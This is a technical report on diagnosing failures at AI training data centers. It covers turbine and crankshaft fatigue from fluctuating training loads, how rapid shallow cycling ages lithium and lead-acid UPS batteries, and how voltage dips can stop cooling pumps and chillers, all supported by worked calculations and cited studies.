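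Low load can also disturb the flame. According to *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), modern low-emission combustors work as intended only above roughly half of rated load, or about 35% with upgrades. Below that, the controls add pilot fuel or switch to a different kind of flame. If the combined load on seven 35 MW turbines fell from 200 to 40 MW, they would be running at 16% of their rating. Holbrook and colleagues treat this as an emissions problem, but each switch could also move the hottest spots on the liner, so an investigator should count the switches.

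### What maintenance counters miss

Manufacturers set inspection dates by counting running hours and starts, giving extra weight to harsh operation. EPRI's *Hot Section Maintenance Interval Estimation for General Electric Combustion Turbines* (2005) describes GE's rule for its large F-class turbines, which is to overhaul the hot parts after 24,000 weighted ("factored") hours or 900 weighted starts, whichever comes first. A normal start counts as one and a fast start as two. The maintenance factor is the weighted count divided by the actual count, so a factor of 2 halves the interval.

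The inputs EPRI lists don't include load swings between a start and a stop. A turbine that ran for 8,000 hours with ten starts would have used a third of its hours and about 1% of its starts. If its load dipped every 22 seconds, it would also have gone through 1.3 million dips, which the hour and start counters wouldn't record.

Trips, or emergency shutdowns, do count toward the starts allowance. TWI's *What are the factors influencing maintenance intervals for gas turbines?* equates one trip from full load with eight normal starts. At that ratio, two full-load trips a week would add about 830 factored starts a year, nearly all of the F-class allowance. The overhaul would be 2.7 years away based on running hours alone.

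EPRI also disputes GE's practice of counting hours and starts separately. Long hours at high temperature cause creep, a slow stretching of the metal, and creep and fatigue make each other worse. Under GE's rule, a turbine with 23,999 hours and 899 starts doesn't yet need an overhaul. An engineering code for boilers and pressure vessels instead adds the fractions of life used, so a part that has used half its creep life and half its fatigue life has no life left. In tests on one heat-resistant alloy, metal that had used 10% of its creep life failed after using just over 10% of its fatigue life. EPRI acknowledged that GE's limits might be cautious enough to allow for this. If they aren't, a turbine that runs around the clock under a swinging load could crack before it reaches either limit.

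Running below full load may partly compensate, because the hot parts are cooler. Williams recorded exhaust temperatures on one GE turbine for 19 months and calculated that its maintenance intervals could be 9% longer (*Updating calculations of maintenance intervals, factored hours*). That figure comes from Williams's own formula, not from parts that lasted longer, and GE's guidance doesn't extend intervals for part-load running.

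### Speed changes and blade resonance

The gas pressure around a turbine is slightly uneven, so each blade gets a repeating push as it goes around. Hossain and colleagues explain that the pushes come at the rotation frequency and whole multiples of it. Engineers plot these frequencies against the blades' natural frequencies in a Campbell diagram and choose a running speed where none match.

For example, if a turbine turns 60 times a second, five times its rotation frequency is 300 Hz. A blade with a natural frequency of 306 Hz is safe at normal speed but resonates if the turbine runs 2% fast. Hossain and colleagues adopted a 1.5 Hz limit on frequency changes, which is 2.5% of 60 Hz. They also note that small manufacturing differences can make one blade vibrate much more than its neighbors, so a single cracked blade doesn't rule out resonance.

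An investigator needs a speed record for every shaft of an aeroderivative turbine, a type derived from jet engines. *AI Data Centers Time to Power*, a GE Vernova paper by Chaaban, Hart and De Simone, describes designs with two or three shafts, in which only the low-pressure turbine's speed sets the generator's frequency. Blades on the other shafts can change speed with load even when the generator holds 60 Hz.

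### Why an islanded site is more exposed

Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, counted seven 35 MW turbines operating at Southaven, Mississippi. Suppose a plant of that size runs as an island, its machines have an inertia constant of 3 seconds, and a failed training job suddenly removes 50 MW. The frequency starts to rise at

*f*₀ × Δ*P* ÷ (2 × *H* × *S*) = 60 × 50 ÷ (2 × 3 × 245) = 2.04 Hz per second

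where *f*₀ is the normal frequency, Δ*P* the lost load, *H* the inertia constant and *S* the plant's total rating. Each turbine loses about a fifth of its rated load. If the fuel controls remove the surplus power evenly over 1.5 seconds, the frequency peaks about 1.5 Hz above normal, right at Hossain and colleagues' limit for blades.

On a public grid with 100,000 MW of similar machines, the same loss would raise the frequency by only 0.005 Hz per second. At an aeroderivative plant, the frequency could rise faster than in the example, because only the masses that turn with the generator resist a change in its speed. With an inertia constant of 1.5 seconds, the frequency would initially rise by 4 Hz per second.

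An island also has few other machines to make up for the lost output when one stops. If seven turbines share 200 MW and one trips, the other six run at 95% of their rating. If a second trips, the remaining five would each need to produce 40 MW, which is more than they can, so the site must cut its computing load at once or lose all five. Each trip also adds to that turbine's count of factored starts.

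A generator connected to a weak grid is still exposed to a data center's load swings. Siemens Energy estimates that it can take on two to three times as much of a swing as the same machine on a strong grid.

Holbrook and colleagues give the closest thing to an engineering account of the problem at a working site. They report that the load at Colossus 1 jittered by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, which excited torsional modes and used up shaft life, and that this led xAI to install 150 MW of Megapacks. If that is right, the trouble began before the batteries were installed, whereas Malik's article doesn't make clear which came first. But Holbrook and colleagues name no source and don't mention cracks. The jitter they describe is also slower than the torsional modes in the published shaft studies, so it must have had sharp edges or the turbines must have had unusually low-frequency modes.

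In the seven-turbine example, a 20 MW jitter three times a second would change the frequency by only about 0.02 Hz in either direction. Jitter that fast is therefore unlikely to explain a cracked blade, though it could still damage a shaft.

### Crankshafts, dampers and couplings

A piston engine's crankshaft twists each time a cylinder fires. At 1,800 revolutions per minute, each cylinder of a four-stroke engine fires 15 times a second, so a twelve-cylinder engine with even firing pushes its crankshaft 180 times a second. Designers keep the strongest twisting frequencies away from the crankshaft's natural frequencies. They also fit a torsional damper, often a heavy ring in thick silicone fluid, which turns some of the vibration into heat. A flexible coupling, usually with rubber elements, lets the engine and generator twist slightly relative to each other.

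Damper fluid breaks down with heat and age, and rubber hardens or tears. Either change can bring back a resonance that the designer had removed. A repair crew should therefore keep the damper and coupling for testing, even if they look sound.

Misfire can have a similar effect. If one of the twelve cylinders stops firing, the pushes on the crankshaft become uneven and a 15 Hz rhythm appears. If the coupling has a natural frequency near 15 Hz, a persistent misfire can overheat its rubber and overload the shaft.

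Sudden load changes make irregular combustion more likely. CIMAC's *Transient Response Behaviour of Gas Engines* (2011), a position paper from the international council of engine makers and users, describes how this happens in engines that inject gas at each cylinder's intake. When the load jumps, the engine adds gas almost at once, but the turbocharger needs time to supply more air. If the mixture becomes too rich, it can knock, which means that part of it explodes instead of burning smoothly. An engine near full load is already close to this limit, so it can take only a small further increase in load. When the load drops, the fuel can fall faster than the air, and too much air causes misfire. A training load that rises and falls could push the same engine toward both knock and misfire.

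Some engines handle sudden load increases much better than others. CIMAC compared a high-efficiency gas engine with a sturdier, less efficient one and a standby diesel. The high-efficiency engine, which had a large, slow turbocharger and little spare boost pressure, could not handle a jump from zero to 40% load.

### Manufacturers' load-step limits

ISO 8528-5, the standard for engine-driven generators, limits how far the frequency may move after a sudden change in load and how long it may take to recover. Kohler's *ISO 8528-5 and Generator Transient Performance* gives the limits for class G3. The frequency of a gas engine set may fall by up to 15% or rise by up to 10%, and must recover within three seconds. The frequency of a diesel set may fall by no more than 7%.

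The steps in the test are much smaller than many training swings. Caterpillar's *Transient Performance Specifications for Diesel Generator Sets* says that a diesel set typically reaches full load in three to six steps, which average 17–33% of its rating. A jump from 20% to 100% load is well outside that range. If the load jumps every second, an engine that needs three seconds to recover cannot do so before the next jump.

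CIMAC places most gas engines in class G4, where the buyer and manufacturer set the limits by agreement. Someone investigating a broken crankshaft should ask for that agreement early. Jenbacher, a gas-engine maker, warns that ignoring its technical instructions can damage an engine and void the warranty.

Turbine makers are less specific, and none appears to have published a numerical load-step limit for a turbine. Penn State's Chaudhuri called shortened equipment life a major concern among manufacturers, according to excerpts in skybrian-links. Chaaban and colleagues say that the ISO step-load test doesn't apply to aeroderivatives and offer no number in its place, but they warn that torsional vibration can damage couplings and gear teeth as well as shafts.

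Siemens Energy suggests keeping fluctuations at the machine's terminals below 1–2%, depending on the shaft. If that means a percentage of the turbine's rating, the limit for a 35 MW turbine would be 0.35 to 0.7 MW. The company also says that a gradual change of up to about 10% per second adds little torque. At that rate, a 50 MW change at the seven-turbine plant would take about two seconds.

### Reading the broken surface

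In a twisted shaft, the greatest tension runs along a 45-degree helix, and fatigue cracks often follow a helix too. Bending pulls along the length of the shaft, so it produces a crack straight across. Crankshafts often break in bending, at the rounded corner where a crankpin meets its arm. Such a break suggests a worn bearing or poor alignment more strongly than it suggests the electrical load.

The crack pattern can also show how severe the twisting was. Cracks tend to follow one helix if the torque varies but always acts in the same direction, and can follow two opposite helices, forming an X, if the torque reverses. On a turbine carrying a substantial load, an X suggests resonance strong enough to overcome the steady torque.

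A helical fracture alone doesn't prove fatigue, because a single sudden overload can break a brittle shaft in a similar way. A short circuit at the generator could cause such an overload, as could connecting the generator to the grid when the two aren't synchronized. Torsional cracks can also start lengthwise or crosswise, especially at a keyway.

A fatigue crack often leaves curved bands on the broken surface, called beach marks, where its growth paused or changed pace. Under an electron microscope there may be much finer lines, called striations, each of which can correspond to one stress cycle. If a crack grew 10 mm with striations half a thousandth of a millimeter apart, it took about 20,000 cycles. The source of the stress determines how long that would have taken:

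| Stress cycle | Time for 20,000 cycles |
|---|---|
| Shaft resonance at 20 Hz | 17 minutes |
| Training round every two seconds | 11 hours |
| Dip every 22 seconds | 5 days |
| One start a week | 385 years |

In this example, several kinds of power swing can explain the crack's growth, but starts can't. The count is a minimum because it leaves out the time the crack took to form, and because the two faces of a torsional crack often rub the marks away.

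The starting point of a crack matters as much as its path. A pore or a speck of foreign material where the crack started suggests a manufacturing defect, and a corrosion pit suggests poor storage. Thick oxide on the crack faces in a hot part means the crack had been open for some time, perhaps since before the machine reached the site.

### Logs and comparison machines

A turbine's control system usually records speed, exhaust temperature, vibration, starts and trips. An engine's may also record knock and the exhaust temperature of each cylinder, which drops when that cylinder misfires. The investigator should line these records up with the power recording and look for changes that begin when a training job begins. If an earlier inspection report shows that a crack was there before the first training job, the training load didn't start it, though it may have made it grow.

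The best comparison is with identical machines on a steady load, with similar hours, starts and maintenance. Suppose 3 of 14 turbines at a training site cracked, compared with 1 of 40 elsewhere. If the load made no difference, chance would put at least three of the four cracks at the training site about 5% of the time, so this result would suggest that the load contributed. A single crack among the 14 and none among the 40 would be very weak evidence, since chance would produce that result 26% of the time.

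### Rival explanations

Many sites are running used machines. Bot Mutiny's *AI Data Centers Are Buying Used Gas Turbines and Jet-Derived Units* (2026) summarizes a Reuters report that developers are buying second-hand and mothballed turbines because new ones take about six years to arrive in the US. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI data centres are bringing old aircraft engines back to life*, reported that xAI was installing eight refurbished jet-derived turbines. A rental unit, like those from Solaris at Memphis, may have been installed at several sites and run by a different operator at each.

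The previous owner's records are therefore essential. GE's normal limit before a rotor inspection is 5,000 factored starts or 200,000 factored hours, according to Combined Cycle Journal's *Are your GE B/E-Class hot parts and rotor*. A new turbine running continuously would reach the hours limit in about 23 years, but a used one may already be close to it when it arrives.

Hurried installation is another likely cause. Holbrook and colleagues forecast a shortage of 288,000 data-center construction workers in 2027, and piston-engine plants compete with the data center for electricians and for millwrights, who align the machines. A misaligned shaft bends once per revolution, or 5.2 million times a day at 3,600 revolutions per minute. The signs of misalignment are a crack straight across the shaft and strong vibration at running speed from the first day, regardless of the computers' workload.

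Poor maintenance is easier to check. Holbrook and colleagues cite a Caterpillar engine whose first major service is due at 20,000 hours, or about two and a half years at 8,000 hours a year. If a crankshaft broke sooner, a missed major service can't be the reason, but dirty oil or an ignored misfire could be. For turbines, the investigator should also check whether crews blew cool air through a hot machine so they could open it sooner. Combined Cycle Journal's *OEM’s team identifies challenges facing 7EA users, provides guidance, offers solutions* reports that owners were concerned when GE revised its guidance on how this practice affects a rotor's maintenance factor.

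Two causes can also act together. A small casting flaw might never grow under a steady load but break the part within months under a fluctuating one. The manufacturer would then blame the load and the owner would blame the casting, and both would be partly right. The laboratory can find the flaw, but investigators need the comparison machines to determine whether similar flaws stay harmless under a steady load.

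## Estimating how long batteries last under rapid cycling

Unlike steel, a battery has no endurance limit. It loses capacity even when idle, and cycling adds to the loss. A battery that smooths a training load may switch between charging and discharging thousands of times a day. Whether that could wear it out within weeks, as some of Malik's sources reported, depends mostly on the battery's type and its size relative to the load.

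### How lithium batteries age

A lithium-ion battery stores energy by moving lithium ions into its negative electrode, usually graphite, and releases energy when the ions move back. The types are named after the material in the positive electrode. Large stationary batteries now commonly use lithium iron phosphate (LFP), while many electric cars use one of two nickel-based types, NMC or NCA.

Calendar aging is the capacity loss that occurs even when a battery is idle. The liquid between the electrodes slowly reacts with the graphite and forms a film that traps lithium. Heat speeds up this reaction, and so does a high state of charge (how full the battery is). A UPS battery normally stays fully charged so that it is ready for an outage, but this makes its cells age faster. In simulations from *Linking Calendar and Cycle Ageing in Lithium-Ion Batteries* (2026), cells that rested at 60% charge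 in warm conditions lost more capacity from resting than from cycling. Cells that rested at 10% lasted 10 to 14 years even at 40 °C. The researchers had checked their model against only one set of operating conditions, so the pattern is more reliable than the number of years.

Cycle aging comes from use. Graphite swells as it takes in lithium and shrinks as it releases it, which opens small cracks. The liquid electrolyte then reacts with the fresh surface inside the cracks and traps more lithium. *Degradation of Commercial Lithium-ion Cells as a Function of Chemistry* (Preger, Barkholtz and colleagues, 2020) describes a test of nearly three years at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory. All three types of cell tested lost capacity faster when more of their capacity was used in each cycle (a greater depth of discharge).

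The C-rate is the charging or discharging power relative to capacity. A full battery empties in an hour at 1C and in five minutes at 12C. In the Sandia tests, discharging LFP and NMC cells at up to 3C made little difference to how long they lasted. Fast charging is riskier because lithium can reach the graphite faster than the graphite absorbs it, and the excess coats the surface as metal. This plating is more likely when a cell is cold or nearly full.

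A high C-rate also heats the cells. The heat rises with the square of the current, so doubling the current quadruples the heat. The effect of heat on aging depends on the type of cell. When Preger and colleagues tested cells in a warmer chamber, the LFP cells faded faster but the NMC cells faded more slowly, probably because there was less lithium plating.

### Cycle ratings of different battery types

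Engineers usually measure battery use in equivalent full cycles, calculated by dividing the total energy discharged by the battery's capacity. Two discharges of 50% make one full cycle, and so do 400 discharges of 0.25%. Manufacturers commonly consider a battery worn out when its capacity falls to 80% of the original.

| Battery type | Full cycles before capacity falls to 80% | Basis |
|---|---|---|
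| LFP | 2,500–9,000 | Sandia tests, partly extrapolated |
| NMC | 200–2,500 | Sandia tests |
| NCA | 250–1,500 | Sandia tests |
| Lead-acid, UPS type | Typically a few hundred | Common engineering figure for deep cycles |
| Nickel-zinc | No comparable independent figure | Mostly sellers' claims |

The ranges are wide because temperature, cycle depth and discharge rate varied between tests, all within the manufacturers' limits. Most of the LFP cells were still above 80% when the researchers reported their results, so the researchers extended the trend to estimate when those cells would reach that level. They charged every cell at 0.5C and used no cycle shallower than 20%. A smoothing battery may charge many times faster and go through cycles a hundredth as deep, so none of these ratings applies directly to it.

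Lead-acid batteries are still common in UPS systems but are poorly suited to smoothing. Discharge forms lead sulfate on the plates, and a full recharge removes it. If the battery stays partly charged, the sulfate crystals grow and harden until recharging no longer dissolves them. But a battery used for smoothing must stay partly charged so that it can absorb surplus power when the load drops. An ordinary lead-acid UPS battery therefore deteriorates when used this way.

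Nickel-zinc batteries can deliver high power, and their water-based electrolyte doesn't burn. The zinc electrode is their weak point. Zinc dissolves during discharge and settles back unevenly during charging, so the electrode slowly changes shape and can grow zinc needles that short-circuit the cell. No independent test of nickel-zinc batteries under an AI training load appears to be public, so a buyer should ask for one before relying on a seller's cycle rating.

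### A worked example

A 40 MW site with five minutes of UPS storage has a battery of 40 × 5 ÷ 60 = 3.33 MWh. Suppose the load swings by 30 MW for one second, and the battery covers all of it. The swing moves 30 MW × 1 second, or 8.3 kWh, which is 0.25% of capacity. The rate is 30 ÷ 3.33, or 9C.

If the swing comes every 22 seconds, it happens 3,927 times a day. At 0.25% of a full cycle each, these swings add up to about 9.8 equivalent full cycles a day. A battery rated for 250 full cycles would reach its limit in about 25 days, and one rated for 5,000 would take about 17 months. The lower rating is plausible for a lead-acid battery or for an NCA battery that performs like the worst one tested at Sandia, and the higher rating is near the middle of the LFP range.

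The load from many training jobs changes much faster. If it alternates every second between two levels 30 MW apart, the battery can hold the supply at the midpoint by delivering 15 MW for one second and absorbing 15 MW the next. Each swing moves only half as much energy, but the 43,200 swings a day add up to the equivalent of 54 full cycles.

| Full-cycle rating | One-second swing every 22 seconds | Load alternating every second |
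|---|---|---|
| 250 | 25 days | 5 days |
| 2,500 | 8 months | 6½ weeks |
| 5,000 | 17 months | 3 months |
| 9,000 | 2½ years | 5½ months |

By this count, even a good LFP battery could need replacement within months.

The average C-rate understates the strain on the battery. In the 22-second example, the battery runs at 9C for one second and then recovers at about 0.4C for the other 21. The average is 0.8C, but because heat rises with the square of the current, the cells produce about as much heat as they would at a steady 2C.

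The direction of the swing also matters, because a UPS may limit how fast its battery can charge. Absorbing a 30 MW dip in load would require the battery to charge at 9C. Mohammadi and colleagues put the maximum recharging power of a grid-interactive UPS, which can also support the public grid, at 20–25% of its rating, so a 40 MW system could absorb only 8 to 10 MW of the dip.

### Why shallow cycles may do less harm

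Energy counting assumes that 400 swings of 0.25% do as much damage as one full discharge. Experiments suggest that they do much less.

*Impact of micro-cycles on the lifetime of lithium-ion batteries* (Soto, Berrueta and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment that added small charges and discharges to the normal deep cycles of lithium-ion cells. Cells with extra cycles of 0.5% depth lasted nearly 3,000 equivalent full cycles, while cells with only deep cycles lasted no more than 1,500. But both groups survived a similar number of deep cycles. Roughly half the energy that passed through the cells with extra cycles therefore did no measurable harm, and estimating their wear from total energy would have greatly overstated it.

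Members of the same research group have since looked for the reason. *Impact of micro-cycles on the lifetime of lithium-ion batteries* (Nováková, Berrueta and colleagues, 2024) used electrical measurements to separate the processes inside the cells and also concluded that such cycling can extend life. *In Depth Battery Aging Analysis* (Nováková, Berrueta and colleagues, 2026) also examined opened aged cells and found that micro-cycling degrades batteries differently from deep cycling. These papers support one another, but because they share so many authors, they are weaker confirmation than work from separate laboratories.

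*Aging evaluation of high power lithium cells subjected to micro-cycles*, by Ceraolo, Lutzemberger and Poli, reports an experiment at the University of Pisa that is closer to the conditions in a smoothing battery. They charged and discharged a high-power NMC cell in short bursts that peaked at 10C and each moved 1.4% of its capacity. After about 200,000 of these cycles over nine months, the cell's capacity and internal resistance had barely changed.

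Those cycles add up to about 2,800 equivalent full cycles. The 22-second example would reach 200,000 swings in seven weeks, but it would take more than nine months to move that much energy relative to capacity. This result makes it unlikely that shallow cycling alone would ruin a suitable lithium battery in a few weeks. But it comes from one cell in a chamber at 22 °C, and the researchers regularly corrected its charge level, so a pack of thousands of cells in a hot room could do worse.

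How often the power swings repeat may also affect battery life. Frenander and Thiringer (2023), in *Low Frequency influence on degradation of commercial Li-ion battery*, discharged NCA cells from a Tesla Model 3 in pulses that repeated every 1 to 256 seconds. Shortening the period between pulses shortened the cells' lives until the period reached ten seconds, below which it made no measurable difference. A training dip every 22 seconds is in the range where the period affected cell life.

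That finding needs some caution because the trend became statistically significant only when the researchers split the results at 0.1 Hz, a boundary they chose partly because the trend seemed to change there. The pulses were also part of full discharges, so the tests don't show the effect of shallow cycling alone. In all but one of the pulsed tests, the cells lasted longer than cells discharged at a steady 1C.

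Mohammadi and colleagues, by contrast, warn that frequent shallow cycling can speed up aging when a UPS also provides services to the grid. Both can be true, because shallow cycles do less harm per unit of energy than deep discharges but still add some wear to a battery that would otherwise sit idle.

### EasyRider's 60 years

Jensen and colleagues estimated a much longer life for the batteries in their rack prototype, EasyRider. They ran an aging model for LFP cells on the battery current their controller produced while smoothing a recorded training job. On an H100 trace, the cells averaged about 0.05C, and the model predicted about 60 years before capacity fell to 80%. On a trace with deeper and more frequent swings, the average rose to about 0.26C and the predicted life fell to about a decade.

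The battery would probably need replacing much sooner than 60 years because of calendar aging. The 60-year figure comes from a model taken from a study of cycle life in hybrid cars, and the researchers conclude only that cycling wouldn't be what limits the battery's life.

The two predictions are consistent with simple energy counting, but only with a generous cycle-life rating. If the averages include both charging and discharging, 0.05C amounts to 0.6 full cycles a day, or about 13,000 in 60 years, and 0.26C amounts to 3.1 a day, or about 11,000 in 10 years. Both totals are above the best Sandia result of 9,000 cycles.

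Most of the difference from the worked example comes from the battery's size. The prototype's battery holds 74 ampere-hours at about 100 volts, or 7.4 kWh, which is enough to run its 10 kW rack at full power for 44 minutes, compared with five minutes in the example. Jensen and colleagues deliberately oversized it, and smoothing used less than 1% of its capacity.

If the prototype had only five minutes of storage and its life shrank in proportion, the 60-year figure would fall to about seven years and the ten-year figure to little more than one. The 40 MW example puts more strain on its battery than the H100 trace would, and the same scaling gives a battery life of three to four years. That estimate is optimistic because the example needs a discharge rate of 9C, while the prototype's cells have a maximum of 2.4C.

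### What could wear out a battery in weeks

Heat alone is unlikely to explain early battery failure. A common rule of thumb is that a battery ages twice as fast for every 10 °C rise in temperature, so one that would last ten years at 25 °C would last two and a half years at 45 °C.

A cooling failure is more serious. If 5% of the energy in the 22-second example turned into heat in the cells, they would produce about 68 kilowatts of heat. With no cooling at all, 33 tonnes of cells would warm by about 7 °C an hour. The cell in the Pisa experiment had a limit of 60 °C. A battery starting at 25 °C would reach that temperature in about five hours.

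A lead-acid UPS battery could plausibly wear out in weeks if it took over smoothing. *Battery Second Life* (2026), a review of laboratory aging experiments, lists six nearly new lithium cells that fell to between 43% and 73% of their original health within 120 cycles. At 9.8 full cycles a day, 120 cycles would take 12 days. The review selected these cells because they were short-lived, so they don't show how long lithium cells usually last.

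A battery that is too small suffers in several ways at once. Halving its capacity doubles both the C-rate and the number of full cycles a day, and each cell produces four times as much heat. A designer can make this mistake by considering only how much energy the battery must store. Jensen and colleagues give the minimum as

*E* = *ε* × *P* ÷ (*γ* × *β*)

where *P* is the rack's rated power, *ε* is the largest drop as a fraction of that power, *β* is the permitted ramp per second, and *γ* is the share of the battery's capacity available for smoothing. For a 10 kW rack with an 80% drop, a ramp of 10% per second and 20% of the capacity available, the answer is 400 kilojoules, or 0.11 kWh. But so small a battery would have to absorb 8 kW, which is 72C. At the 2.4C limit of the prototype's cells, the rack needs at least 3.3 kWh, 30 times as much.

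Faulty controls could also damage a battery. A battery returns slightly less energy than it takes in, so its charge level gradually falls unless the controls correct it. With a 5% loss, the battery in the 22-second example would go from half full to empty in about a day. Errors in the control settings can instead push the charge level up. Without its correcting software, the EasyRider battery drifted to about 62% charge after a few hours. The software later brought it back to 50% in about 20 minutes. A battery that drifts to its upper or lower charge limit can't smooth the next power swing properly, and one that stays nearly full ages faster.

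Imbalance can overload part of a battery while the rest is fine. Large batteries have many strings of cells connected in parallel, and a string with lower resistance takes more of the current. If one string out of ten has half the resistance of the others, it carries 1.8 times the average current. At an average of 9C, that string would run at about 16C. A new string placed among old ones can be overloaded in the same way, so it may wear out unusually fast.

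Finally, the owner may have replaced batteries that still worked. A warranty might allow 3,650 full cycles, or one a day for ten years. The load in the 22-second example would use those up in about a year, and the load that alternates every second would do so in under ten weeks. A monitoring system that treats every small swing as a cycle would count 5,000 in little more than a day.

Owners may also plan to replace batteries well before they wear out. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) models solar-powered sites that replace their LFP batteries in year 13, when the cells still have about 89% of their original health. The model uses hourly steps, so the 89% figure applies to daily solar charging, not rapid cycling.

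Four of these explanations could plausibly lead to replacement within weeks: the wrong battery type, a badly undersized lithium battery, a control fault and an overcautious replacement rule. Ordinary cycling probably couldn't make a well-chosen lithium battery need replacing that soon.

### Measurements that would decide it

The first test measures capacity. A technician charges the battery fully, discharges it at a fixed rate and temperature, and adds up the charge that comes out. Frenander and Thiringer discharged each cell twice, over about three hours each time, and averaged the results. Some of their cells regained capacity after a rest, so every test should follow a rest of the same length.

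Internal resistance matters as much as capacity in a battery that must deliver high power. A technician measures it by applying a brief pulse of current and dividing the change in voltage by the change in current. If a pulse of 100 amperes lowers a cell's voltage by 0.1 volts, the resistance is one milliohm. Frenander and Thiringer used ten-second pulses at 30%, 50% and 70% charge, because resistance depends on how fully the cell is charged.

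A battery can fail this test while its capacity is still good. Suppose a cell has 3.2 volts at rest, loses 0.4 volts to its resistance at full load and must stay above 2.5 volts. If its resistance doubles but its capacity is unchanged, the voltage under load falls to 2.4 volts and the UPS shuts down. In a battery used only for smoothing, by contrast, a loss of capacity may hardly matter. Ceraolo and colleagues suggest that such a battery could stay in service until it has only 50–60% of its original capacity.

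The operating logs should include:

- **Charge and discharge, recorded separately.** They nearly cancel in a one-minute average.
- **Peak current in each string.** The total current can't reveal that one string is overloaded.
- **Cell temperatures.** Room temperature may be normal while cells in the middle of a pack overheat.
- **State of charge.** The hours spent nearly full or nearly empty show whether the controls worked.
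- **Alarms and the reason for replacement.** These may show that a warranty or software limit triggered the replacement.

An unused battery from the same delivery is the best comparison. If it has lost as much capacity as the battery in service, the training load didn't cause the loss.

| Finding | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Capacity and resistance both near new | Replacement rule or control fault |
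| All cells worn evenly, with energy use near the rating | Ordinary cycle aging |
| Worst wear in the hottest cells | Poor cooling |
| One string worn much more than the others | Uneven sharing of current |
| A few weak cells scattered among healthy ones | Manufacturing defects |
| Unused batteries equally weak | Storage conditions or a bad batch |

Some variation in lifespan between cells is normal. Frenander and Thiringer found large differences even among cells put through identical tests, so one weak cell is little evidence of how long the others will last.

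### Wear and fire

A worn-out battery usually just stores less energy or delivers less power. Thermal runaway is a different kind of failure, in which a cell generates heat faster than the heat can escape. Above a certain temperature, the materials inside the cell react with one another and release more heat, along with flammable gas. The heat can then trigger thermal runaway in neighboring cells.

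The usual triggers of thermal runaway are an internal short circuit, overcharging, physical damage and external heat. LFP cells are harder to set off than NMC or NCA cells and release less heat, but the gas they give off can still burn or explode in a closed room. Lead-acid batteries can also overheat when overcharged, and both lead-acid and nickel-zinc batteries can produce hydrogen.

Cycle count alone is not a reliable guide to a battery's fire risk. Fast charging can both wear a battery out and make it dangerous, because it can plate lithium inside a cell, which reduces capacity and can grow into an internal short circuit. If a cell loses voltage at rest, runs hotter than its neighbors at the same current, swells or gives off gas, operators should treat this as a safety warning rather than ordinary wear. They should stop cycling the battery, isolate it and follow the manufacturer's emergency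 procedure. They should not run a capacity test on it, because fully charging it could start a fire.

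## Finding why cooling equipment fails

There is less public evidence that power swings damage cooling equipment than that they damage turbines or batteries. Malik's article gives no example involving cooling, and the best-known cooling outage at an AI training site, in Abilene, Texas, has a different stated cause. The argument that swings could damage cooling equipment rests on computer models and simple physics. A swing can affect a pump or chiller almost instantly through the voltage, which is the more likely route, or much more slowly through the heat from the chips.

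### Voltage dips

Chiller compressors and cooling-tower fans typically use induction motors, a common type of alternating-current motor. According to *EMT Modeling and Coordinated Mode-Transition Ride-Through Control of Modern Data Centers* (2026), these motors connect directly to the grid, and undervoltage protection switches them off during disturbances. They may slow down or stall before the protection acts, and *Comparison of Open-Source PSCAD EMT Models for Large-Scale AI Data Centers* (2026) notes that they must speed up again once the voltage returns.

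Newer plants increasingly put a variable-frequency drive, which controls the motor's speed electronically, between the supply and the motor. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026), a review of modeling evidence, reports that data centers that stay connected through a voltage dip draw nearly constant power. This means their current rises as the voltage falls. A drive that behaves this way draws 25% more current at 80% of normal voltage and may shut down to prevent damage.

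An ordinary training swing probably causes a much smaller dip than that. The voltage falls by roughly the change in reactive power (power that flows back and forth without doing useful work) divided by the supply's short-circuit capacity, a measure of its strength. If a load rises by 80 MW at a power factor of 0.95, its reactive power rises by about 26 megavolt-amperes. The voltage then falls by 2.6% on a supply with a short-circuit capacity of 1,000 megavolt-amperes, and by 6.6% on a weak one with 400. Motors generally tolerate a 10% drop. A swing could still stop a pump if the voltage was already low, a technician had set the drive's limits too tightly, or the swing tripped a generator first.

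Repeated dips are a separate risk. According to the same review, many sites count dips and transfer to backup power only after a set number occur within a certain time. A series of dips could therefore move a site to backup even if none was deep enough to stop a motor.

*Open-Source Multi-Fidelity EMT Modeling of Data Center Loads* (2026) simulates a cooling drive during a half-second dip. The motor in the model has an inertia constant of 0.5 seconds. A fully loaded pump with that inertia would slow to two-thirds of normal speed half a second after losing all driving torque, and to half of normal speed after one second. This would barely warm the coolant. The problem becomes serious if the drive stays off until someone resets it, or if the chiller's controls delay a restart for several minutes to protect the compressor.

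*Hosting Capacity Assessment of Data Centers with Voltage Ride-Through Capability* (2026) points out that the UPS and its battery mainly protect the computers. If the pumps stop while the chips keep running on the UPS, nothing carries away the chips' heat. An investigator should check the wiring diagram to see whether the pumps in the coolant distribution units also have UPS power.

### How long the coolant lasts

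Suppose a 120 kW rack holds 50 kg of water and loses all flow at full load. The water warms at

*P* ÷ (*m* × *c*) = 120,000 ÷ (50 × 4,186) = 0.57 °C per second

where *P* is the heat in watts, *m* the mass of water and *c* the energy needed to warm one kilogram by one degree. It gains 20 °C in 35 seconds.

Both the 50 kg of water and the even heating are assumptions in this calculation. Without flow, the water beside the chips warms first. If the cold plates held 5 kg and no heat reached the rest of the water, those 5 kg would warm by 20 °C in 3.5 seconds, although the surrounding metal would slow this somewhat.

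*Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* (2026) simulates six racks on one coolant distribution unit, which would also have little time before overheating if cooling failed. Each rack in the model absorbs 12,000 joules per degree of warming. If the six racks produced 150 kW in total and lost their cooling, they would warm by about 2 °C per second. In under eight seconds, they would go from the target of 62 °C to the throttling point of 78 °C, where the chips slow down to protect themselves.

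Stopping the job slows the rise in water temperature. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) lists an H100 chip at 700 watts under full load and about 100 when idle. If the whole rack's heat fell in the same proportion, the 50 kg of water would take about four minutes to gain 20 °C. But an emergency stop also cuts power sharply, so a sudden drop on the power chart may be the result of a cooling fault rather than its cause.

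A chiller failure warms the hall more slowly as long as the pumps keep running. For example, a 10 MW hall with 100 tonnes of circulating water would warm by 1.4 °C a minute, or 10 °C in seven minutes.

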